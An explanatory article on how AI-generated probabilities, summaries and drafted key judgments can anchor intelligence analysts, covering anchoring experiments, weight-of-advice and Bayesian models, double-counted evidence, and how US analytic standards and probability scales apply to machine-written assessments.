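# Presenting machine recommendations to intelligence analysts without anchoring their judgment

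## What analysts do, what machines now give them, and what anchoring is

Intelligence analysts answer questions from ministers, military planners and police chiefs about what other states, armed groups and other threats abroad are doing or are about to do. They study satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from spies, then write a judgment based on information that is incomplete, often secret and sometimes deliberately false. AI systems can now rank and summarize incoming reports, attach a probability to an answer and draft the judgment itself. But people who see an answer before they have formed their own tend to end up nearer to it, whether or not it is right. An agency that gives its analysts such a system therefore has to decide when they should see its answer, in what form, and with what sources and caveats.

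### From question to judgment

*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation because it can go where they cannot. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit sources who can. Satellites photograph missile sites that no planner will visit, and intelligence services intercept the messages of people plotting attacks.

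Analysts matter most where this material leaves gaps. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, wrote that nobody needs analysis where the facts settle a question (essay reprinted in Bruce, 2016, *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*). Adversaries try to keep the gaps open by guarding the facts that analysts most want and spreading false ones.

A finished judgment has two parts, which outsiders often run together. Likelihood is how probable the analyst judges an event to be. Analytic confidence is how good the analyst judges the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood to be. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers, illustrates the pair with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and add that confidence in this is moderate.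 To write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, is nonsense, since an analyst with poor evidence has no business being nearly certain. American analysts take their likelihood terms from a fixed scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on which "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent and "likely" 55 to 80. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.)

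Take an invented case. A defense minister asks whether Country X will test a ballistic missile within the next 30 days. The analyst has four useful items:

- a satellite image of fuel trucks at the launch site;
- a public notice warning ships away from a stretch of sea for five days;
- a recruited source's report that the president wants a test before a summit;
- an intercepted message granting the launch engineers two weeks' leave.

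The leave order fits poorly with the other evidence, the source has been wrong before, and fuel trucks also appear for routine drills. Working alone, the analyst estimates a 40 percent chance, with low confidence. The American scale calls that "unlikely."

### Four forms of machine recommendation

A machine recommendation is any AI output that proposes an answer to an analytic question. The table lists four forms, from least to most directive, as the analyst of Country X might encounter them.

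| Form | What appears on the analyst's screen | What the analyst still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of reports | 300 overnight reports in order of relevance: the fuel trucks first, the shipping notice second, the engineers' leave at place 212 | The whole answer |
| Summary or answer with citations | "Reporting points to preparations for a test," with links to the image, the notice and the source's report | A likelihood, a confidence level, and a check that the selection is fair |
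| Probability | "70 percent" | The reasons and a confidence level |
| Drafted key judgment | "Country X will likely test a ballistic missile within 30 days. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because imagery and a shipping notice agree." | Approval, or a rewrite |

Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence product, and often the only part a busy reader takes in. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director expects AI tools both to triage material for analysts and to help draft key judgments.

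The order of the rows reflects how much of the finished answer the machine supplies, not how strongly each form sways people, which only experiments can settle. A ranked list contains no conclusion, but an analyst who stops after the top twenty reports will not learn about the engineers' leave. A bare probability is more definite than a summary but gives the analyst no reasons to dispute.

### Anchoring

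Anchoring occurs when a value or answer that someone has already seen influences their later judgment more than it should as evidence. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. They first said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the quantity by moving up or down from it. The median estimate of that percentage was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

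People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds a student can only multiply the first few terms and extrapolate, and both groups extrapolated far too little.

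Another experiment in the same article more closely resembles an analyst reviewing a machine's figure. One group of subjects gave values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that they judged the odds to be 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a particular side of it. A second group received the first group's median values and gave their own odds. Unbiased reviewers should have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, which is consistent with anchoring on even odds or on the value they were given. Neither group was well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often the events occurred. Events that the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, while events that the reviewers put at 34 percent, on average, happened 26 percent of the time. The first group was overconfident and the reviewers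 were underconfident, so it matters whether an analyst produces estimates or reviews them.

A number from a wheel carries no information, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error, but an estimate from a system that has processed 300 reports may well be informative. Suppose an analyst who would have said 40 percent sees the machine's estimate of 70 percent and writes 60. That 20-point difference could be anchoring, sensible learning or both, and nobody can tell which from that single judgment.

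Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who did most to bring this research to analysts, warned that analysts who take over a subject inherit their predecessors' estimates and may adjust them too little. The warning appears in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He also noted evidence that knowing about anchoring is not an adequate cure. He suggested setting earlier judgments aside and thinking the problem through from scratch, but conceded that no experiment had shown that people can do this or that it would work.

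### Three errors that resemble anchoring

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting that belief, and to play down evidence that doesn't. Davis's example is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing, but took the movements for exercises or defensive precautions because they believed Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force. A decade later, their supervisor recalled that the team had put off raising the alarm until it saw one sign, then another, then a third, by which time the war was under way.

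A machine's draft can cause both anchoring, which shifts the analyst's estimate, and confirmation bias, which affects how the analyst treats evidence. The figure of 70 percent raises the analyst's own estimate, and the analyst then takes the evidence to mean that the engineers are resting before a launch.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. The analyst who never reaches the leave order at place 212 shows automation bias without having seen a number. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) uses a related term, over-reliance, for the failure to correct a mistaken AI recommendation. Both terms apply only when the machine is wrong, whereas anchoring can occur whether or not it is. If Country X does test its missile, the analyst who drifted from 40 to 60 percent will have moved closer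 to the truth, though perhaps for a bad reason.

Confident human assessments had similar effects long before AI. Davis tells of a top-level official in 1973 who read a selection of incoming traffic and suspected that war was coming. The official then read the responsible analysts' assessment that war was unlikely, gave up his own view, and sent the assessment on to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. He later regretted it. This is only an anecdote, and deferring to specialists is usually sound, but it suggests that forming a view first may not be enough to protect it.

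Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have been more accurate. An analyst who remembers one bad machine forecast may dismiss many good ones that follow. A procedure that only makes analysts more suspicious can therefore replace one kind of error with another. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

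### Why intelligence is a hard case

Eigner and Händler describe AI-assisted decisions as a repeating cycle in which information arrives, the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the person learns from the outcome when to trust the next suggestion. A weather forecaster completes this cycle every day, but an intelligence analyst may wait years for the outcome or never learn it.

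The missile question is unusually easy to check, because after 30 days analysts will know whether a missile was launched. Even then, they cannot tell from one outcome whether 40 or 70 percent was the better estimate; they need a long run of similar forecasts. Other questions are never settled. If a ruler masses troops and then sends them home, outsiders may never learn whether he lost his nerve or was bluffing all along.

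Analysts' own habits weaken the feedback further. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out that vague forecasts let people give themselves the benefit of the doubt, and that hindsight leads even experts to exaggerate how much they knew beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman add that people do not naturally group their past predictions by probability, so someone whose "90 percent" forecasts come true only half the time may never notice. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, found that the agencies regularly graded samples of finished products for analytic quality but did not try to establish whether the judgments had been accurate.

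Secrecy makes it harder to check advice when it is given. The analyst cannot call the recruited source to ask for the president's exact words. Access rules may also bar the analyst from a report that the machine cites, or bar the machine from the most revealing report. In the second case, the machine's 70 percent figure is based on less evidence than the analyst thinks.

Adversaries also try to deceive analysts. Davis recounts that before the 1973 war, the Egyptian government deliberately reinforced the belief that it could not fight without a rebuilt air force, while it planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles. The deception succeeded because it agreed with what American and Israeli analysts already thought. Machine advice can make a deception more convincing. If Country X issued its shipping notice as a bluff, the notice would raise both the analyst's estimate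 and the machine's, and their agreement would look like confirmation even though both relied on the same false item. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people are more confident when their evidence overlaps than when it is independent, though their predictions are less accurate. The National Research Council suggests that statistical checks for outliers and inconsistencies may help with manipulated data. Such checks seem more likely to catch a clumsy forgery than a false story that fits the rest of the file.

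### Techniques and standards

Agencies already had two defenses against biased judgment when AI systems arrived. One was structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step written procedures that aim to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which checks each item of evidence against every hypothesis. The National Research Council traces structured techniques to Heuer's writings. Artner and colleagues note that use of the techniques grew in the years after US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

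Analytic standards are official rules for sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and argument in intelligence products. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the flawed Iraq estimate of October 2002 led Congress in 2004 to require reviews of how well agencies reason and express uncertainty. The American standards followed in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) revised in 2015. The directive does not name anchoring, but it tells analysts to be alert to the influence of "existing analytic positions or judgments".

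## Theory: how advice moves a judgment, and when the movement is an error

The missile analyst raised their estimate from 40 to 60 percent after seeing the machine's estimate of 70 percent. Theory provides a way to measure this change and a benchmark for how large it should have been.

### Weight of advice

Experiments on advice usually ask a person for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the revision closes:

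weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. For the missile analyst it is 20/30, or 0.67. The weight is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it fully.

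Himmelstein and Budescu report that the average weight given to advice commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, likewise found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Much of this research therefore concerns people who take too little advice, whereas the worry about anchoring is that they take too much.

An average may also match no individual analyst. If seven analysts ignore the machine and three copy it, the mean weight is 0.3, though no one moved three-tenths of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking as a choice between declining, adopting and compromising. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar pattern in what people believe about an AI's accuracy. Across 7,200 trials, 240 participants learned after each trial whether the AI had been right,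 then said how likely it was to be right in future. On average their answers moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark implied, but 67 percent did not move at all, and the rest covered nearly the full distance. The paper also notes that an unchanged answer may hide a small change of mind. The American likelihood scale could hide a large one, because an analyst who goes from 25 to 44 percent writes "unlikely" both times.

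The formula requires a recorded first estimate. An analyst who opens the machine's draft before reading the reports never makes one, so a final estimate of 65 percent could reflect a large shift or none. In that case, researchers can only compare analysts who saw the draft with others who did not.

The formula also fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Suppose an analyst at 68 percent sees the machine's 70, rereads the order giving the launch engineers leave, and writes 60. The weight is −4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart, and limits the remaining ratios to the range 0 to 1. This method gives a weight of 0.41 on a personal AI's advice. A single weight fitted to the pooled forecasts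 was 0.55, so weights from different studies may not be comparable.

Yes-or-no judgments have the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree. Yet agreement can still change a judgment by making the analyst more confident in it.

### A benchmark for the right amount of movement

Bayes' theorem gives the benchmark and is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, or 7/3. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if a missile test is coming divided by its probability if one is not.

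Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, adapted this rule to a person who chooses between two answers with a machine's help. They gave each ingredient an exponent:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (data ratio)^α × (machine ratio)^β

The prior odds are what the person believed before seeing any evidence. The data ratio is the strength of the evidence the person examined, and the machine ratio is the strength of the machine's output as evidence. When all three exponents are 1, the equation is Bayes' theorem. A β above 1 represents anchoring, because the person gives the machine's output more weight than its strength as evidence justifies. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias.

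Suppose that an analyst and a machine both start from a 50 percent chance that Country X will test a missile, which is odds of 1. The analyst's evidence alone points to 30 percent, a ratio of 3/7. The machine is equally reliable, works from independent evidence and arrives at 70 percent, a ratio of 7/3. Then:

- with β = 1, the final odds are 1 × 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, or 50 percent;
- with β = 2, the final odds are 1 × 3/7 × (7/3)² = 7/3, or 70 percent.

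In the second case the analyst ends up at exactly the machine's figure, despite having taken contrary evidence into account. The weight of advice is 1, but only 0.5 was justified.

By the same arithmetic, the analyst who went from 40 to 60 percent may have been right to move that far. Multiplying odds of 2/3 by 7/3 gives 14/9, or 61 percent, so 60 percent is almost exactly right if the machine is as reliable as the analyst and uses independent evidence. If the machine is less reliable, or uses the same reports, the analyst has probably moved too far.

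Estimating β therefore requires knowing how informative the machine's output is. Even then, a high value has more than one possible cause. An analyst may give the machine too much weight because they wrongly believe it is nearly always right. The remedy for that would be an accurate account of its record, not a change in when its answer appears. The equation also predicts no effect of timing, because the order of multiplication does not change the product. Seeing the machine's answer early can do harm only if it changes the exponents or how the analyst reads the evidence.

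In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated similar exponents for professional radiologists, using X-rays that the same radiologist had judged both with and without an AI's probabilities. The exponent was 0.26 on the AI's prediction and 0.88 on the radiologist's own assessment. An analyst who combined evidence this way would move from 30 percent to only 37 percent after seeing the machine's 70 percent. So professionals do not always overweight machine advice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated badly or updated correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

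### Counting the same evidence twice

Rastogi and colleagues assume that the machine's output and the person's data are independent given the true answer. This will often be false in an intelligence agency, because the analyst's data and the machine's output come from many of the same reports.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for combining two people's probabilities, p and q, when their evidence is independent:

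combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For estimates of 30 and 70 percent, this gives 50 percent. For two estimates of 70 percent, it gives 0.49/0.58, or about 84 percent, which is higher than any average of the two could be. If the analyst reached 70 percent from the satellite image and the machine reached it from the shipping notice, there are two separate reasons to expect a test, and together they justify more confidence than either does alone. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the rule as in effect adding the other party's evidence to one's own.

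If both estimates are based on the same image and the same notice, the second adds no evidence, and together they justify only 70 percent. Easwaran and colleagues correct for shared evidence by dividing out the probability that evidence alone would support. The table applies their correction to two estimates of 70 percent.

| What the shared evidence supports by itself | Justified combined estimate |
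|---|---|
| 50 percent (nothing relevant is shared) | 84 percent |
| 60 percent | 78 percent |
| 70 percent (everything is shared) | 70 percent |

An analyst who cannot see which reports the machine used does not know which row applies. The error also grows as more analysts adopt the machine's estimate. If three analysts each adopt its 70 percent and their manager treats the three estimates as independent, the rule gives 93 percent, even though all three come from one machine's reading of one set of reports.

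Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an analyst puts the chance at 70 percent from one image, and an equally good machine puts it at 60 percent from that image alone. The machine's lower figure is a reason to think the analyst read slightly too much into the image, so the estimate should fall to around 65 percent. The rule for independent evidence instead raises it to 78 percent.

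Agarwal and colleagues found signs of double counting. In the model that best fitted their data, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment, though both rested on the same X-ray. Judged against a panel of specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Double counting can explain this reduction, but underweighting cannot, because a person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

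### Why zero influence is the wrong goal

An agency could eliminate anchoring on machines by never showing analysts a machine's estimate, but the analysts would then lose any useful information in it. The weight the machine's estimate deserves depends on how accurate the analyst and the machine are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

A numerical question makes this precise. Suppose that the analyst and the machine each estimate how many missiles Country X has, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *a* be the analyst's typical error, *m* the machine's, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The weight on the machine that minimizes the expected squared error is a standard result in statistics:

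best weight = (a² − r·a·m) / (a² + m² − 2·r·a·m)

| Analyst's typical error | Machine's typical error | Best weight if errors are unrelated (r = 0) | Best weight if errors overlap (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles | 20 missiles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 missiles | 10 missiles | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 missiles | 20 missiles | 0.2 | 0 |

Ignoring the machine is right in only one of these six cases, and copying it is right in another. When the analyst's and the machine's errors overlap, the more accurate of the two should get more weight than it otherwise would, because the other adds less new information. If they are equally accurate, each should get half the weight even when their errors overlap, but the overlap makes consulting the machine less useful. Averaging the two estimates cuts the typical error from 20 missiles to 14 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 17 if they overlap.

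Full deference can be rational for probabilities too. Easwaran and colleagues show that a person should adopt another party's probability outright if both started from the same view and only the other party has learned anything since. A machine that has read everything the analyst has, plus 300 more reports, could meet that condition if it also weighs evidence as well as the analyst does. It would not meet the condition if the analyst had read the most revealing intercept and the machine lacked access to it.

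*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 41,000 human judgments in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. In 1,000 typical cases, the person's initial choice conflicted with correct AI advice about 210 times and with incorrect advice about 130 times. People adopted the correct advice in 34 percent of those conflicts and resisted the incorrect advice in 80 percent, so they were right in roughly 175 of the 340 disagreements. They would have been right in 130 if they had always ignored the AI, and in 210 if they had always followed it. They lost more right answers by resisting good advice than by accepting bad advice. However, the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, and an analyst seldom knows how often an AI is right about geopolitical questions.

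No fixed weight on advice can produce appropriate reliance, because the analyst has to tell good advice from bad case by case. That is harder when people and machines make mistakes on the same cases. Berger and colleagues simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle disagreements. That person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong.

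Researchers can use an experiment to separate anchoring from justified updating without knowing the ideal weight. One group of analysts sees the machine's 70 percent before reading the reports, and another group sees it afterward. Both groups end up with the same information, so if their average estimates differ, at least one group has departed from the benchmark. The comparison doesn't show which one, because analysts who see the machine's figure late may hold too firmly to their own estimates.

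### Why people anchor, and what each explanation implies

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which people start at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away in small steps until they reach a value that seems acceptable. An analyst who would accept anything from 25 to 55 percent would then stop at 55 if the machine's estimate were 70, and at 25 if it were 10.

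If this is right, more time and effort should weaken anchoring, but the evidence conflicts. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with a total of 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were twice or half the true figure. Estimates averaged about 1,570 kilometers longer after high hints than after low ones, and a time limit did not significantly change that gap. People under the limit answered about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried, so this was a weak test of felt pressure. By contrast, Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time disagreed more often with an AI's wrong answers, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists appeared to give AI advice more weight under time pressure.

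The difference may come from what people could do with the time. Someone who does not know the length of the Volga can gain little by thinking about it for another minute, but someone with a case file can use that minute to check the machine's answer against the file. If so, extra time would help analysts mainly when they spend it on the underlying reports.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in *Comparing Is Believing* (1999). On this account, a person who compares the true value with an anchor first considers whether the anchor might be correct, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are then easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate. An analyst who wonders whether 70 percent is right thinks of fuel trucks and the coming summit, and gives less thought to the engineers' leave.

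More time alone would not fix this, since the analyst could spend it recalling more facts of the same kind. Arguing against the anchor should help, because it brings the neglected facts to mind. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this in two studies, one with experts in a real-world setting. People anchored less when they gave reasons why the anchor was inappropriate.

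Selective accessibility, the theory behind the technique, has weaker support than the technique itself. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016), in *Anchoring*, defended the theory by pointing to similarities between anchoring and other effects of easily recalled knowledge. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, looked for its distinctive effect in four experiments, tried another method in a fifth, and found no support for it. In a further test, reported in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example of its category. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified and want to discard the current version of the insufficient adjustment theory as well.

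Arguing against an anchor may still work even if this explanation is wrong. But without a sound explanation, it is hard to predict whether a technique that reduced the influence of a bare number will also reduce that of a machine recommendation that comes with reasons and citations. Arguing against the anchor also pushes the analyst only away from the machine's estimate. An analyst at 30 percent who ought to move to 50 may stay at 30 after listing only objections to the machine's 70.

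### Anchoring without a number

A drafted judgment can influence an analyst even if it contains no probability. Röseler and colleagues cite an experiment that used semantic anchors, in which people judged the feelings of story characters. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure. In an intelligence draft, the order of the facts or the list of explanations may act as an anchor.

Two accurate drafts about Country X could frame the evidence differently. One opens with fuel trucks at the launch site and the notice to shipping, then adds that the engineers' leave could be a rest before launch. The other opens with the leave order and adds that fuel trucks also appear for routine drills. Neither gives a likelihood. In Rastogi and colleagues' equation, such wording could distort the data ratio as well as the machine ratio, because it changes how the analyst reads the evidence. An analyst who felt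 free to reject the draft's conclusion might still keep its reading of the leave order.

The choice of hypotheses can matter more. If a draft considers only "test" and "routine drill," the analyst may never ask whether Country X issued the shipping notice as a bluff before the summit. In Bayesian terms, leaving out a hypothesis gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because updating only multiplies it.

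The way a draft divides up the possibilities can also affect the answer. Easwaran and colleagues point out that their rule treats every option on a list as equally likely at the start. If the draft lists "test" and "no test," a test starts at 50 percent. If it lists "short-range test," "long-range test" and "no test," a test starts at 67 percent, though nothing about Country X has changed. With the first list, two independent estimates of 70 percent justify about 84 percent. With the second, they justify only about 73 percent if each divides its 70 equally between the two kinds of test, because 70 is barely above the starting 67. Easwaran and colleagues suggest setting the starting probabilities deliberately, which an analyst can do only after noticing how the draft has divided the question.

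Weight of advice cannot detect any of this, because the draft contains no number to put into the formula. In a judgment-first workflow, analysts record an estimate before seeing the machine's. But a recorded "40 percent" would not show that an analyst had considered a bluff and dropped the idea after reading the draft. To detect that, the analyst would also have to write down the competing explanations and the evidence for each.

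## What analytic standards require of a machine-written assessment

ICD 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to include in a published assessment much of what a bare "40 percent" leaves out, such as the sources, assumptions and competing explanations. The directive does not mention AI, but it covers every analytic product, including those first drafted by a language model. Agencies therefore have to work out how its rules apply to machine-written drafts.

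### The rules in force

The substance of ICD 203 dates from January 2015. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 concerned only annual training and the ombuds, the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026.

AI has a separate directive, ICD 505, which the Director of National Intelligence signed on January 17, 2025, and which ODNI has since amended to reflect new executive orders. Four provisions of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bear on machine recommendations:

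- Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI.
- Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what the AI finds or recommends.
- Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and the sourcing rules.

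Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 505 addresses anchoring on a machine's recommendation, and ICD 505 leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. Analysts' right to reject a finding also does not determine when they should first see it. An analyst who reviews a finished draft reads its conclusion before deciding whether to reject it.

ICD 505, the AI directive, also exempts free public tools from nearly all of its requirements if the agency has not modified them and uses them on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about published shipping notices therefore has no duty under the directive to label the result.

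### What each standard asks of a machine draft

ICD 203 sets five general standards, the last of which contains nine tradecraft standards. One general standard is that analysis should draw on all available relevant information. This standard can be a reason to use AI. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (2024) warns that British analysts who choose not to use AI risk breaching a similar rule on comprehensive coverage. The standard can also count against a machine's draft if the system had no access to relevant information, such as a key intercept.

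ODNI's first tradecraft standard, on source quality, requires analysts to describe what makes a source more or less credible, such as its access, motives, age and possible use in a deception. A machine summary that gives every report one line of equal length does not meet this standard, because the reader cannot tell that the recruited source in Country X has been wrong before. Deception is harder to handle than a poor track record. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, presents a system for monitoring geopolitical events on the social media platform X and reports weaknesses in how it dealt with adversarial content.

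The same standard covers "methodologies." In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) argued that this word is broad enough to include a note on what an AI tool contributed. But he added that analysts may not know what it contributed, since AI also sorts and processes material before they see it. The missile analyst could disclose that a machine wrote the draft without knowing that a ranking model had ranked the engineers' leave 212th.

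The second standard concerns uncertainty. The product must give the likelihood of the event and the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and it should explain what causes the uncertainty. Where appropriate, it should also name signs that would change the estimate. A machine that returns "70 percent" has given only the likelihood.

Under the third standard, readers must be able to tell evidence from assumptions and judgments. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarizes this as "drove evasively" has replaced three observations with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool report the observations first, then offer evasion as a possible reading and cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. If a later report showed that someone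 else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its interpretation. PHIA, the office that sets common standards for British intelligence assessment, makes a slightly different distinction, asking analysts to separate judgments that rely on available information from those that rely exclusively on assumptions.

This third standard is the best official protection against anchoring that involves no number. An analyst who reads "fuel trucks are at the launch site" can still decide what the trucks are there for, but one who reads "Country X is fueling a missile" has to notice the interpretation before disputing it.

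The fourth standard requires plausible alternative hypotheses, with their assumptions and the signs that would make them more or less likely. McMahon adds that a tool should explain why each alternative is weaker than the main judgment. A language model can list ten alternatives in seconds, so their presence alone is weak evidence of careful analysis. For Country X, the draft should at least consider a routine drill and a bluff before the summit. If all the alternatives in a draft are implausible, the analyst has reason to suspect that the machine wrote them to fill a required heading.

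The fifth and ninth standards need less adaptation. The fifth requires relevance to the customer. The ninth requires visuals where they help and holds them to the same rules as text. *The Cipher Brief's Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article from May 2026, warns that very polished visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports.

The sixth standard, on argument, calls for sound reasoning and acknowledgment of significant contrary evidence. Language models write fluent arguments, but those arguments may not reflect how the models reached their answers. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* leaves judgment to humans because it does not regard a model's account of its reasoning as a faithful record. People also rationalize after the fact, and ICD 203 applies to the written argument whether a person or a machine produced it. An analyst can check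 whether the cited evidence supports the conclusion, but should not take a persuasive explanation as proof of how the machine weighed that evidence.

The seventh standard covers changes from earlier judgments. Analysts must say whether a major judgment differs from what the agency published before, and what new information or reasoning explains the difference. A machine's estimate can also change because the model was replaced. Suppose its estimate for Country X rises from 45 to 70 percent in the week when the agency installs a new model. The analyst should run the previous week's reports through the new model. If it returns 70 percent for those as well, the rise came from the new model rather than events in Country X.

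The eighth standard requires the most accurate judgments that the available information allows, worded clearly enough to check later. Under it, analysts should not avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. "Country X may test a missile in the coming period" fails this standard because almost no outcome could contradict it. Adding a date and a likelihood fixes the wording but does not show whether the machine's estimates are accurate.

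### Three probability scales, and what a machine means by "confidence"

ICD 203 ties each likelihood term to a range of percentages. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (March 2025). NATO doctrine uses a five-step scale. Each column below runs from least to most likely, and terms in the same row are not equivalent.

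| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40 to below 50% | Likely: 60–90% |
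| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Highly likely: above 90% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95 to below 100% | |

The missile analyst's estimate of 40 percent is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. On NATO's scale it falls on the border between "unlikely" and "even chance." The British scale also has gaps between its terms, so it has no term for an estimate of exactly 50 percent.

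A language model that has read documents from all three could easily mix up their terms, for example by writing "likely" for 85 percent in an American product, where the correct term is "very likely." It may not learn much about correct usage from past American products either. A veteran editor of thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. It would be safer to have the machine produce a number and use a fixed table to convert it into the agency's term.

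ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with high confidence that a test is likely" breaks the rule, and a hurried minister could take it to mean a test is almost certain. The UK government draws the same distinction between confidence and likelihood.

In machine learning, "confidence" usually means a score for how likely the model's answer is to be right. Suppose an image-recognition system labels a vehicle "missile transporter, confidence 0.92." Under ICD 203, that is at best a likelihood, and it amounts to 92 percent only if about 92 of every 100 labels with that score are correct. An analyst cannot learn from the score that the image is three weeks old or that Country X has used decoys before, both of which matter for analytic confidence. If a screen shows "Confidence: 70%" beside "Country X will test a missile," the analyst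 may copy the wrong word into the product. "Estimated likelihood: 70%" would be a better label.

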